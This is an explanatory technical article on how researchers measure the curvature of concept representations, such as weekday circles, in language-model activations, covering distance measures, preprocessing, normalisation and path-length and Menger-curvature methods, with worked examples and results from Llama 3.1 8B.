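# Measuring the curvature of concept representations in neural network activations

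## What it means for a concept's representation to be curved

A neural network represents a concept such as the day of the week with a different pattern of internal activity for each day. Each pattern is a list of numbers, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a space with one dimension per number. As the concept's value changes, the point may move along a straight line, or it may follow a circle, a helix or a less regular curve. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks compute, have found both straight and curved arrangements in language models.

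Researchers often study concepts in neural networks with linear methods, such as training a linear classifier to read a concept from the network's activations, or adding a fixed vector to the activations to change what the model writes. These methods are usually justified by the linear representation hypothesis, roughly the claim that networks represent concepts as directions in activation space. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 612 papers that had used the term by December 2025, up from 5 by the end of 2022. A substantial fraction of the work they classified assumed the hypothesis to justify a linear method. This assumption can mislead researchers when a concept's values lie on a curve, and how badly it misleads them depends on how much the curve bends.

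### Activations, concept values and seven points on a circle

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and carries a vector for each token through a stack of layers. This vector is called the residual stream, and each layer adds its output to the stream. An activation is the vector the network holds at one layer and one token while it processes an input. It typically has hundreds or thousands of entries.

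Tuesday is one value of the concept "day of the week". The activation vector at the word "Tuesday" reflects the surrounding sentence as well as the day. Averaging the activations over many inputs that share a concept value removes much of the effect of the surrounding text, and this average is the centroid for that value.

Seven centroids in a space of a thousand dimensions are hard to picture, so the usual first step is principal component analysis (PCA). The first principal component is the direction along which the data vary most, and each later one is the direction of greatest variation perpendicular to those before it. A plot of the first two components can hide bending in the third. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) showed this for weekday loops that look circular in the first two components.

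An idealised version of the weekdays makes the geometry exact. Take seven equally spaced points on a circle of radius 1, number the days from Monday (k = 0) to Sunday (k = 6), and put day k at

(cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7)).

The two coordinates stand for two perpendicular directions in activation space, and every other coordinate is zero. Neighbouring days are about 51.4 degrees apart. The distance between them is 2π/7 ≈ 0.898 along the circle and 2 sin(π/7) ≈ 0.868 in a straight line. Sunday is as close to Monday as Monday is to Tuesday. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found circular arrangements of weekdays in the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. Real activations are noisier and less regular than these seven points.

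### Manifolds and their dimensions

A flat subspace is a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent, and it need not pass through the origin. A manifold is a more general, continuous set of points that looks flat when one zooms in far enough, as the earth's surface does to someone standing on it. If the activations for a concept's values lie on a curve or surface, that curve or surface is called the concept manifold.

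The vectors for the seven days of the week do not by themselves show that the network represents anything in between, because countless curves pass through any seven points. Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, suggested in the company's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that a continuous representation becomes more plausible if a model represents "midnight on Tuesday" somewhere between Tuesday and Wednesday. A network's vectors also do not have to form one smooth manifold overall. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that token embeddings (the vectors with which a model starts each token) do not form one, and assumes smoothness only within small neighbourhoods of related meaning.

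A manifold's intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on it, while its linear dimension is the number of dimensions of the smallest flat subspace that nearly contains the data. Jazayeri and Ostojic (2021), in *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity*, explain the difference with a ring. One angle locates any point on a ring, so its intrinsic dimension is one however it lies in space. Its linear dimension is two if it is flat and three or more if it is warped. The paper also describes a group of mouse neurons that track which way the animal's head points. The joint activity of these neurons formed a ring so twisted that its linear dimension was much larger than its intrinsic dimension of one.

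The weekday circle has intrinsic dimension one and linear dimension two. Counting principal components gives only the linear dimension. Fadanni, Pacelli and colleagues (2026) warn in *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions* that such linear methods suit flat manifolds and can greatly overestimate the intrinsic dimension of curved ones.

A network might use extra dimensions to represent a simple quantity z because this lets the next layer compute more functions of z with a linear operation. Modell and colleagues point out that a gentle arc is enough if later layers only need to read off z linearly. If those layers also need z² or z³, a linear operation can supply them only when the curve extends into further dimensions.

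The tangent space at a point on a manifold is the flat subspace that best matches the manifold near that point; for a circle, it is the tangent line. A geodesic is the shortest path between two points that stays on the manifold, and its length is the geodesic distance. The geodesic from Monday to Thursday runs through Tuesday and Wednesday and has length 6π/7 ≈ 2.69. The straight line from Monday to Thursday cuts across the inside of the circle, and its midpoint is about 0.81 away from the nearest day. Turning Monday into Thursday by gradually adding a vector moves the representation along this line, through the empty region inside the circle.

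### Curvature from inside and from outside

Mathematicians use "curvature" for two properties. Intrinsic curvature is what can be detected by measuring distances and angles within the manifold. Extrinsic curvature is how the manifold bends in the space around it. *Foundations of Riemannian Geometry for Riemannian Optimization* (2026) illustrates the difference with an ant on a sheet of paper. If the sheet is folded, it bends in three dimensions, but the ant can't detect this because every distance it can walk stays the same. A sphere is curved in both senses. An ant on it could detect the intrinsic curvature by measuring a large triangle, whose angles would add up to more than 180 degrees.

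A curve has no intrinsic curvature. An ant on a circle can only move forwards or backwards, and over any short stretch its measurements would be the same as on a straight line. (It would return to its starting point after a full lap, but only because the curve joins up with itself.) *A short course in general relativity* (2026) makes the same point using the metric, the rule that converts changes of coordinate into distances. With the angle as coordinate, the unit circle has the same metric as a straight line. A parabola does too if each point is labelled by its distance along the curve.

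*Geometry and the Imagination in Minneapolis* (2018) treats the curvature of a curve as an extrinsic property, because it describes how the curve bends through the surrounding space. Weekdays, months and the size of numbers are represented along curves, so only extrinsic curvature applies to them. A concept with more degrees of freedom, such as colour with its hue, saturation and lightness, could have both extrinsic and intrinsic curvature.

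The extrinsic curvature of a curve is the angle, in radians, that its tangent line turns per unit of distance along the curve. One lap of a circle of radius R covers a distance of 2πR and turns the tangent by 2π, so the curvature is 1/R at every point. The weekday circle has curvature 1, a circle of radius 10 has curvature 0.1, and a straight line has curvature 0.

Curvature alone gives little information about shape. Its unit is one over distance, so multiplying every activation by ten divides the curvature by ten but leaves the shape unchanged. Any smooth curve also looks nearly straight over a short enough stretch. On a circle of radius R, a short arc of length s bulges away from the straight line between its ends by about s²/(8R). As a fraction of the arc's length, the bulge is about s/(8R), or one eighth of the curvature times the arc length. For an arc of length 0.01 on the unit circle,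 that fraction is about 1/800. If the seven days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle, the bulge is 11 per cent of the arc length between neighbouring days and 21 per cent between Monday and Wednesday.

Distances follow the same pattern. For a short geodesic distance r and the corresponding straight-line distance t, Bernas and colleagues give the expansion

t² ≈ r² − κr⁴/12,

where κ is the square of the curvature defined above. Dividing by r² gives t²/r² ≈ 1 − (r/R)²/12 on a circle, so halving the window cuts the relative shortfall in t² to a quarter. For neighbouring days the formula yields t ≈ 0.867, against the exact 0.868. Only the product of curvature and window size is informative, and a figure for curvature needs the window beside it. The weekdays themselves set a lower limit here, because no two of them are closer than 0.898 along the circle.

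### The path of a single text

Another line of research uses "curvature" for a different object, the path formed by a model's activations at successive tokens of a text. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (Hosseini, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures the angle between each step along this path and the next, then averages the angles over the text. In Google's Gemma-2-27B, the paths of natural text were straighter in the middle layers than in the first layer, and shuffling the tokens weakened this straightening.

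The curvature of a token-by-token path describes how the model's state moves through one passage. The weekday centroids are averages over many passages, taken at one layer and grouped by the day mentioned, and a model could place them on a circle whether the path of each text is straight or crooked. Following one token up through the layers also describes only a single input. The angle between successive steps is also a different quantity from the curvature 1/R. For seven evenly spaced weekdays, the angle is 51.4 degrees on a circle of any size, while 1/R shrinks as the circle grows.

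### Readings of the linear representation hypothesis

Researchers have stated the linear representation hypothesis in different ways, and whether a circular representation is consistent with it depends on the version. Lee and colleagues trace the popular version, that networks represent features of the input as directions in activation space, to *Toy Models of Superposition*, a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic. A feature here is any property of the input that a researcher looks for in the activations. In *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024), Lewis Smith, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, pointed out that this claim can be read weakly, to mean that some or many features are directions, or strongly, to mean that all or the vast majority are. He thought that considerable evidence supported the weak reading and that the strong one was much more speculative.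 He argued against the strong reading combined with the assumption that each direction has a single meaning a person could understand. In a later review of the essay, he wrote that he should have called this combination wrong outright.

Lee and colleagues restate the strong reading as an unhedged claim about all features. A single counterexample is enough to refute that claim, and they list several, including circles for weekdays and spirals for numbers. The weak reading, that some features are linear, is harder to test because a defender can always reply that a curved feature isn't one of them. They propose instead that researchers specify the model, layer, feature and dataset for every claim. A feature then counts as linearly represented if multiplying the activation by some matrix W and adding an offset b predicts the feature's value with an average error below a stated tolerance.

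When the weekdays are represented as points on a circle, whether a linear map can recover the day depends on how the day is encoded. A linear map can perfectly recover each day's two coordinates on the circle, but it can't recover the day's number from 0 to 6. Any linear readout rises along one side of the circle and falls along the other, while the day numbers rise for six steps and drop back to 0 in one.

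Olah's reading is broader. He thinks the 2022 wording conflated two claims, that features are one-dimensional and that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense, and that only the second should be called linear. Behaving linearly means that the model combines features by adding their vectors, and that a more intense feature is the same vector made longer. A weekday circle centred on the origin can satisfy both conditions, with each day having its own direction, so that changing the day rotates the vector and changing the intensity changes its length. Olah argued that most interpretability work could adapt to features with several dimensions, but that if addition and scaling failed, the field would have to go "back to the drawing board". He was not confident that his definitions would last.

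Modell and colleagues formalize a version of this reading. They write an activation as a sum over the features present, Σ ρ_f v_f, where ρ_f is the strength of feature f and v_f is a unit vector in a subspace belonging to f. Each v_f is fixed in the older hypothesis, but in the broader one it may change with the feature's value and so trace out a curve.

Treating the circle as two ordinary one-dimensional features side by side does not save the older hypothesis. Engels and colleagues, whose paper prompted Olah's note, count a two-dimensional feature as reducible to simpler ones if its two coordinates are statistically independent after some rotation and shift, or if it splits into parts that never occur together. Latitude and longitude might pass as independent, but on a circle, knowing one coordinate leaves at most two possibilities for the other, however the axes are rotated.

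### Three meanings of "flat"

A concept's representation can be called flat in three senses. In the first, its values lie along one direction. In the second, they lie in a flat subspace with as many dimensions as the concept has degrees of freedom, such as a line for the year or a plane for latitude and longitude together. In the third, they lie in some low-dimensional flat subspace, even if they curve within it.

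| Shape | Intrinsic dimension | Linear dimension | Along one direction? | In a flat subspace of its own dimension? | In some low-dimensional flat subspace? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight segment | 1 | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Patch of a plane | 2 | 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Circle | 1 | 2 | No | No | Yes |
| Warped ring | 1 | 3 or more | No | No | Only if few dimensions suffice |

A smooth, connected manifold has zero extrinsic curvature everywhere exactly when it lies in a flat subspace of the same dimension as the manifold. A circle is one-dimensional but doesn't fit in a line, only in a plane or a larger space, so it has extrinsic curvature. Engels and colleagues accordingly describe their circular representations of weekdays as linear, because a low-dimensional linear subspace contains them, and as non-linear, because that subspace has more than one dimension.

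When a concept has few values, their centroids can also fit in a flat subspace regardless of what the network has learned. Any seven points fit in six dimensions, so finding a six-dimensional subspace that contains all the weekday centroids is not evidence of structure. It would be evidence of structure if they all lay in a plane.

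## Collecting the activations and choosing how to measure distance

Two researchers can study how the same model represents the weekdays and report different curvatures because they used different prompts, layers or distance measures. They make these choices before measuring curvature, and some of the choices can bend a straight representation by themselves.

### Concept, prompts and reading point

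The researcher first has to decide what counts as a value of the concept. Lee and colleagues describe a study of a small transformer trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes trained to tell black pieces from white ones were right only 62 to 75 per cent of the time, which could be mistaken for evidence of a nonlinear representation. When the researchers relabelled the pieces as "mine" or "yours", accuracy reached 99 per cent in the fourth of seven layers.

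Weekday prompts involve a similar choice. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, asked Meta's model Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" A researcher could group the activations by starting day, increment or answer. Wurgaft and colleagues grouped them by answer.

The 49 prompts combined seven starting days with seven increments in otherwise constant wording, with seven prompts for each answer. Each answer's group contains every starting day once and every increment once. So if the starting day and the increment each add their own vector to the activation, they shift all seven centroids by the same amount and don't change the shape the centroids form.

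The month prompts in the same study lack this balance because they combine twelve starting months with only seven increments. Prompts whose answer is January start from June to December, and those whose answer is February start from July to January. Suppose the starting months lie on a circle of radius r in activation space. The average of seven neighbouring points is 0.53r from the circle's centre, and it moves around the centre as the answer changes. The centroids would then form a ring even if the activations contained no information about the answer. Wurgaft and colleagues changed the model's answers by editing these activations, so the activations do contain the answer, but the starting month may still contribute to the ring's size and shape. Using all twelve increments would remove that contribution.

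The layer and token matter because they determine how much computation an activation reflects. A language model of this kind computes each activation from the current token and the ones before it, so at the word "Monday" in the question, it has not yet processed the question mark or computed the answer. Wurgaft and colleagues used the last token of the prompt at layer 28 of 32, reasoning that the model would have finished computing the concept's geometry by then. A researcher who picks the layer with the clearest curve should report the other layers too.

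Measured curvature also depends on where in the layer the activations are collected. In an attention block, the model compares tokens by taking dot products between "query" and "key" vectors. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, point out that one can multiply all queries by an invertible matrix and all keys by its inverse transpose without changing any dot product. The model still computes the same function, but the change can turn a circle of keys into an ellipse. Rotary position encoding, a common way of marking token order, limits which matrices can be used but doesn't remove the problem. The curvature of queries or keys therefore depends on which of these equivalent sets of weights the model has. These transformations don't affect the residual stream, so it is a safer place to measure.

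### Single activations or centroids

Write each activation as μ + e, where μ is the true mean for its day and e is the scatter from everything else, and let σ² be the mean squared length of e. With n independent prompts per day, each centroid misses its μ by a mean squared distance of σ²/n. The errors at both ends add up, so the expected squared distance between the centroids of days a and b is

‖μₐ − μ_b‖² + 2σ²/n.

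On the unit circle with σ = 1 and n = 7 prompts per day, noise raises the typical (root-mean-square) distance between neighbouring days by 17 per cent, from 0.868 to 1.02. It raises the distance from Monday to Thursday by only 4 per cent, from 1.95 to 2.02. A path made of short steps therefore lengthens more than the straight line between its ends, so noise alone can look like curvature. With 100 prompts per day, the distance between neighbours falls to 0.88. This assumes the prompts are independent, but seven questions from one template share any effect of that template.

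Averaging also hides the scatter within each day, since seven tight clusters and seven overlapping clouds can have the same centroids. If a day's activations spread along the curve, their average falls inside it. For example, if each day's activations evenly fill their own seventh of the unit circle, the centroids lie at radius 0.967. Seven centroids are also too few for any method that needs many close neighbours around each point. Single activations provide those neighbours but include the variation that averaging would remove. Whether a researcher uses centroids or single activations, the results should include the scatter within each day.

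Much of that scatter comes from other concepts encoded in the same vectors. Suppose the prompts also vary the month, independently of the day, and the model adds a circle for the month in a separate plane. The individual activations then lie on a two-dimensional surface that spans four linear dimensions, while the days alone would form a one-dimensional circle that spans two. Averaging each day's activations over the same mix of months recovers the weekday circle.

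Averaging does not remove another concept that is correlated with the day. If sentences about Saturday and Sunday are more often about leisure, and this moves both centroids 0.5 perpendicular to the plane of the other days, the seven centroids span three dimensions and the distance from Friday to Saturday grows from 0.87 to 1.00. A fixed template keeps leisure words out of the prompts, but the model may still associate weekends with leisure. Whether that association is part of the concept depends on how the researcher defined the concept.

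### Reducing the dimensions first

Researchers often run PCA before measuring, to reduce noise and computation. Wurgaft and colleagues projected their activations onto 64 principal components, averaged them into centroids, fitted a smooth curve through the centroids and measured lengths in the reduced space. For the weekdays, the projection could not discard anything, because 49 activations span at most 48 dimensions after centring. For their 909 prompts about people's ages, it cut 4,096 dimensions to 64.

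PCA ranks directions by their variance, whatever causes it. The weekday circle has a variance of 0.5 along each of its two axes. If 64 other directions vary more than that across the prompts, a 64-component PCA of the individual activations drops the circle. Fitting the PCA to the seven weekday centroids reduces this risk but gives at most six components.

Small components can also matter more for length than for variance. Suppose the weekday ring is warped, with day k at height 0.3 cos(6πk/7) in a third dimension. The first two components contain 96 per cent of the variance, so a researcher who keeps only enough components to reach 95 per cent would discard the third. But the height changes sharply from one day to the next, so it accounts for nearly a fifth of the mean squared distance between neighbours. Readers therefore need to know how many components the researcher kept and, ideally,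 whether the result changes with a few more or fewer.

### What a change of coordinates can alter

Several alternatives to ordinary Euclidean distance amount to applying an invertible linear map to the activations and then measuring Euclidean distance as usual. With a shift added, this is an affine map, T(x) = Ax + t. Such a map cannot change whether points lie in a flat subspace of a given dimension. The points of a k-dimensional flat subspace have the form p + a₁u₁ + … + aₖuₖ, where the vectors u₁, …, uₖ are linearly independent. The map sends them to

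(Ap + t) + a₁Au₁ + … + aₖAuₖ.

Since A is invertible, Au₁, …, Auₖ are independent too, so the image is again a flat subspace of dimension k. The inverse of T is also affine, so T cannot flatten anything that was not already flat.

Curvature and length ratios, however, can change when coordinates are rescaled. The unit circle has curvature 1 everywhere. Doubling the first coordinate turns it into an ellipse with semi-axes 2 and 1, whose curvature is 2 at the ends of the long axis and 0.25 at the ends of the short axis. Between opposite points of the circle, the ratio of distance along the curve to straight-line distance is π/2 ≈ 1.57. On the ellipse, this ratio is 1.21 between the ends of the long axis and 2.42 between the ends of the short axis.

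Yao and colleagues sort common measurements by the transformations they survive. The table combines some of their entries with the quantities just calculated.

| Quantity | Any invertible affine map | Rotation, shift and uniform scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Exact linear dimension | Same | Same |
| Principal components needed for a fixed share of variance | Can change | Same |
| Intrinsic dimension estimated from distances to neighbours | Can change | Same |
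| Distance ratio | Can change | Same |
| Extrinsic curvature | Can change | Divided by the scale factor |
| Straight-line distance | Can change | Multiplied by the scale factor |

The first row holds only for points that lie exactly in the subspace. Real activations lie near a subspace at best, and a map that stretches the directions outside the subspace can turn small deviations into large ones.

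### Euclidean, whitened and causal distances

Euclidean distance weights every coordinate equally, so coordinates with a large range dominate it. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2026) note in *Sphere Retraction Normalizations* that very large activations can build up across layers in the common design that normalises each block's input but not the residual stream. If a very large coordinate is constant, it cancels out when one activation is subtracted from another, but if it varies, it can outweigh the differences related to the concept.

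Whitening is the usual remedy. It multiplies the centred activations by Σ^(−1/2), where Σ is their covariance matrix, so that they have variance 1 in every direction. The result depends heavily on the data used to compute Σ. If a researcher uses seven centroids that span six dimensions, whitening makes all 21 distances between days equal, which erases the shape. A large sample of ordinary text gives a more useful Σ, but whitening still magnifies directions in which the activations barely vary, which may be mostly noise.

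Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, looked for a more principled distance measure in the model's last step, which scores each candidate token by the dot product of the final activation λ with a vector γ stored for that token, called its unembedding vector. For any invertible matrix A and vector β, replacing every γ by Aγ + β and every λ by (A⁻¹)ᵀλ leaves the output probabilities unchanged. Training depends only on those probabilities, so it cannot determine a unique set of lengths and angles.

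Their solution, the causal inner product, makes concepts perpendicular if they can vary independently, such as a word's language and the gender of the person it describes. Under some further assumptions, one such product of two unembedding vectors γ and γ′ is γᵀC⁻¹γ′, where C is the covariance of the unembedding vectors over the whole vocabulary. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) notes that this is the same as whitening the vectors and taking their ordinary dot product.

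Activations transform the opposite way, so their squared distance is

(λ − λ′)ᵀ C (λ − λ′),

with C in place of its inverse. This is the variance, across the vocabulary, of the change in token scores when one activation replaces the other. A researcher who whitened the activations with C^(−1/2) would shrink the very directions that the formula stretches.

There are good reasons not to treat this distance as the true one. Park and colleagues found a family of causal inner products, with one free parameter per dimension, and had no principle for choosing among them. Lee and colleagues point out that the theory covers only the last layer. The essay *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports that whitening also makes nonsense categories, such as one containing toasters, penguins and submarines, nearly perpendicular, and that the same happens with an untrained unembedding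 matrix. So near-perpendicular concepts are weak evidence that the inner product matches anything the model learned. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025) instead defines an inner product on the activations themselves, chosen to make their assumed building blocks perpendicular.

### Distances from the model's outputs

Another approach treats two activations as close if they lead to similar predictions. For final-layer activations, Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, uses the Fisher information metric, under which a small step δ from activation h has squared length δᵀG(h)δ, with

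G(h) = Wᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)W.

The rows of W are the unembedding vectors, and p lists the model's output probabilities at h. G(h) is the covariance of the unembedding vectors when tokens are drawn with those probabilities. If all tokens were equally likely at every h, G(h) would always equal C, and the Fisher distance would equal the causal distance. In general, G(h) varies with h, and a step that does not affect the predictions has a Fisher length of zero.

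Whether a path is straight depends on the coordinates used to describe it. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) describes each output distribution with two sets of coordinates: the activation itself, and the average unembedding vector, weighted by the model's predicted probabilities. A path that is straight in one set is generally curved in the other. Halfway along a straight path between activations that predict "Paris" and "Berlin", the model gives more probability to words that fit both contexts, such as "the". Halfway along the path that is straight in the average unembedding vector, it predicts an even mixture of the two original distributions.

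For earlier layers, a researcher can run the rest of the network and compare the predictions. Wurgaft and colleagues used the Hellinger distance between two predicted distributions p and q, ‖√p − √q‖/√2, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no overlap. They found a ring of weekdays in the outputs as well, because the model gave a little probability to the days next to its answer. If it had put all its probability on its answer every time, all the days would have been exactly 1 apart and the ring would have vanished, whatever the activations looked like.

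Euclidean distance in the residual stream is a reasonable default because it requires no covariance estimate and no theory of which concepts are independent. Output distances instead measure whether moving along the curve changes the model's predictions. If a curve bends under one distance but not another, the bend depends on the choice of distance as well as on the model.

### Curvature produced by normalisation

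Normalisation in transformers can bend a straight line. Layer normalisation first subtracts the average of a vector's entries from each entry, which projects the vector onto a flat subspace with one dimension fewer. It then divides by the standard deviation of the entries, which puts every vector on a sphere of radius √d, where d is the number of entries. A learned gain for each coordinate stretches the sphere into an ellipsoid, and a learned bias shifts it. RMSNorm, which Zhang and colleagues describe as the standard method today, omits the subtraction.

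Only the division step in layer normalisation can bend a representation, since the other steps are affine. *On the Nonlinearity of Layer Normalization* (2024) proves that, with suitable linear maps before and after it, layer normalisation without gain or bias is projection onto a sphere. If a concept's values lie on the straight segment from (1, −1) to (1, 1), dividing each point by its length turns the segment into a quarter of the unit circle, with a distance ratio of (π/2)/√2 ≈ 1.11 and a linear dimension of two. The amount of bending depends on the segment's length relative to its distance from the origin, so if the same segment were ten times as far away, the ratio would be only 1.002.

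Whether this affects a measurement depends on where the researcher reads the activations. Riechers (2024), in *Geometry and Dynamics of LayerNorm*, explains that a standard modern transformer normalises outside the residual stream, before each attention and feed-forward block, and then normalises the final stream before unembedding. Vectors read from the stream between blocks therefore haven't yet gone through the next normalisation. The original transformer normalised the stream itself after every block, so vectors read between its blocks all lie on a sphere or ellipsoid. Scaling activations to unit length causes the same bending.

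The next block receives the bent version, so the curvature is real at that point in the network. But normalisation would produce it for any concept stored along a straight line that misses the origin. Passing an artificial straight segment of similar size and position through the same step shows how much curvature to expect from normalisation alone.

### What to report

To repeat a measurement, a reader needs:

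- the exact model and its numerical precision (Wurgaft and colleagues used bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only two to three significant digits);
- the concept, its values and the rule for assigning each prompt to a value;
- the full prompt templates, the words that fill them, the number of prompts per value and any prompts left out;
- the layer, the token and the place within the layer, including whether it comes before or after normalisation;
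- whether the points are single activations or centroids, and how widely activations scatter around each centroid;
- every preprocessing step in order, with the data used to fit it, the number of principal components and their share of the variance;
- the formula for distance, the source of any covariance matrix in it, and the space in which the researcher measured lengths.

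## Comparing path length with straight-line distance when the order of values is known

The calendar supplies the order of the weekdays, so a researcher with seven centroids already knows which ones are neighbours. The simplest measure of bending uses that order to lay a path through the centroids, then compares the path's length with the direct distance between its ends:

1. Put the centroids in order and decide whether the last value leads back to the first, as Sunday leads to Monday.
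2. Join neighbouring centroids with straight segments or with a smooth curve.
3. Choose two values and add up the length of the path between them, taking the shorter way round if the path is a loop.
4. Divide by the straight-line distance between the same two centroids.

The result estimates the distance ratio, which is 1 for a straight path and larger for a bent one. Unlike the curvature 1/R, the ratio does not depend on the scale of the activations. *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics* (2026) uses the same ratio for the path a single word's activation takes from layer to layer.

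### The ratio on a circle

An arc that covers an angle θ (in radians) of a circle of radius R has length Rθ. The straight line between its ends, the chord, is the third side of a triangle whose other two sides are radii. Cutting that triangle in half gives a chord of 2R sin(θ/2). The radius cancels in the ratio:

arc / chord = (θ/2) / sin(θ/2).

On a circle, the ratio of path length to straight-line distance is close to 1 for a short arc and reaches π/2 ≈ 1.57 for a half circle, the largest value possible when the path takes the shorter way round.

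A simpler formula holds for short arcs. Write s for the arc's length and κ for the curvature 1/R, so that θ = κs. (Bernas and colleagues use κ for the square of this quantity.) For small x, x/sin x is about 1 + x²/6, and putting x = κs/2 gives

arc / chord ≈ 1 + κ²s²/24.

The same approximation holds for a short stretch of any smooth curve, where κ is the curvature of that stretch. The table shows the results of both formulas for the seven weekdays on the unit circle, along with the ratio for a path of straight segments.

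| Days apart | Along the arc, exact | Along the arc, approximate | Along straight segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.03 | 1.03 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.15 | 1.13 | 1.11 |
| 3 | 1.38 | 1.30 | 1.34 |

The curvature is 1 everywhere on this circle, yet the ratio runs from 1.03 to 1.38. Each ratio should therefore be reported with the separation between the two days, and an average over all pairs of days combines three different ratios. The ratio also does not show where the path bends. For example, a path made of two equal straight pieces that meet at a turn of 87 degrees also has a ratio of 1.38.

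### Segments, splines and closed loops

Straight segments form the shortest path that visits the centroids in order, so the ratio of this path's length to the straight-line distance is a lower bound for every curve that visits them in the same order. On the circle, segments between neighbouring weekdays are 3.3 per cent shorter than the arcs they replace. With twelve months on the same circle, they would be 1.1 per cent shorter.

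The usual smooth alternative is a cubic spline, a chain of cubic polynomials that meet at the centroids with matching slopes and second derivatives. A periodic spline closes into a loop, while a natural spline has two free ends with zero second derivative. A periodic cubic spline through the seven idealised weekdays, parameterised by angle, is only 0.1 per cent shorter than the circle, so it reproduces the ratio of 1.38 for days three apart.

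The spline works well here because the points come from a smooth curve. With real centroids, the shape between the days is unknown, and researchers disagree about whether the arcs between days represent anything in a model. For neighbouring days, whether the ratio exceeds 1 depends entirely on how the points are joined, since it is 1.00 by construction with segments and 1.03 with the spline. For days three apart, the joining method changes the ratio by only 0.05, while the bend raises it by at least 0.34, so longer separations are safer evidence of bending.

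Whether to close the path matters far more. If a researcher leaves the weekday path open, it goes from Monday to Sunday through the entire week, so the path between these neighbouring days is 6 times as long as the straight line between them. The order also matters, since joining the days alphabetically gives a loop 70 per cent longer than joining them in calendar order.

A smoothing spline does not have to pass through the centroids. It is the curve S that minimises

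Σ ‖c_k − S(t_k)‖² + λ ∫ ‖S″(t)‖² dt,

where c_k is the k-th centroid, t_k is its position along the curve and λ sets the price of bending. At λ = 0 the curve passes through every centroid. As λ grows, an open curve approaches a straight line and its ratio approaches 1, so the researcher's choice of λ partly determines the measured bend. A periodic curve instead shrinks towards a single point, because a straight line cannot close. On the weekday circle, this shrinking leaves the ratio unchanged if both lengths come from the smoothed curve. Dividing a smoothed path by the distance between the original centroids would make the ratio too small, possibly less than 1.

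Some smoothing may still be worthwhile, because noise lengthens the path more than the chord. In the earlier noise example (σ = 1 and seven prompts per day), with the scatter spread over many dimensions, noise raises the segment ratio for days three apart from 1.34 to about 1.51. If the days lay on a straight line with the same spacing, the ratio would be about 1.15 instead of 1. With 100 prompts per day, the ratio for the straight line would be 1.01.

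### Curvature from three points

Three points that are not on one line determine exactly one circle, and the Menger curvature of the three points is one over that circle's radius. If the distances between them are a, b and c, and the triangle they form has area A, then

Menger curvature = 4A / (abc).

The area follows from the three distances by Heron's formula,

16A² = (a + b + c)(−a + b + c)(a − b + c)(a + b − c),

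so the calculation is the same in 4,096 dimensions as in two. Three points on a straight line have zero area and zero curvature. Any three weekdays on the unit circle give exactly 1, whichever days the researcher picks, so Menger curvature avoids the shortfall that straight segments cause in the distance ratio. Applied to each day and its two neighbours in turn, it also shows where along the path the bending lies.

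*Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2026) uses another three-point measure, the angle between one step and the next. For two steps of equal length ℓ and a turning angle φ, the two measures are related by

Menger curvature = 2 sin(φ/2) / ℓ.

The turning angle depends on how densely the values sample the curve. On the unit circle, it falls from 51.4 degrees for seven weekdays to 30 degrees for twelve months, while the Menger curvature stays at 1. *The Geometry of Reasoning* (2025) uses Menger curvature for the path of a model's activations through a line of reasoning because this measure reflects distances as well as angles. Hosseini and colleagues computed both measures on the token-by-token paths of texts, but scaled every step to length 1 before computing the Menger curvature. With ℓ = 1, the formula reduces to 2 sin(φ/2), so for any three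 successive tokens the Menger curvature carries the same information as the angle.

Three-point curvature is sensitive to noise. When three centroids lie on a straight line with spacing ℓ, estimation errors move the middle one off the line between the other two by a typical distance of h = √(3σ²/2n), where σ² is the mean squared scatter and n is the number of prompts per value. For small errors, this creates a false curvature of about 2h/ℓ². Halving the spacing therefore quadruples the false curvature, while using four times as many prompts only halves it. The error that noise adds to the distance ratio falls faster as n grows, in proportion to 1/n.

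In the noisy example with seven prompts per day, three neighbouring days have a typical Menger curvature of 0.89 on a straight line and 1.15 on the circle, so the two shapes are hard to tell apart. Even with 100 prompts per day, the straight line gives 0.32. Choosing points further apart makes the shapes easier to distinguish. For Monday, Wednesday and Friday, again with seven prompts per day, the straight line gives 0.28 and the circle 0.96. However, a wide triple averages over local changes in curvature.

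### Distances along the curve in Llama 3.1 8B

Wurgaft and colleagues measured path lengths for four concepts in Llama 3.1 8B. Besides the weekday and month questions, they asked the model which letter comes one or two places after a given letter, and how old Bob is if he is one to ten years older than Alice. They fitted a cubic spline exactly through each concept's centroids in the space of the 64 principal components of layer 28. The spline was periodic for weekdays and months and natural for letters and ages.

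The researchers kept the letters and ages in their usual order. For weekdays and months, they ordered the centroids around the loop by their angle in the plane of the first two principal components, so the order came from the activations. For the weekdays, it matched the calendar.

They built a second curve from the model's output probabilities, also averaged by answer, and measured lengths along it in Hellinger distance. To measure a path between two values, they cut it into 150 short pieces and added up their lengths. They then correlated distances in activation space with distances along the output curve, measuring the activation distances once along the activation curve and once in a straight line.

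| Concept | Correlation, along the activation curve | Correlation, straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
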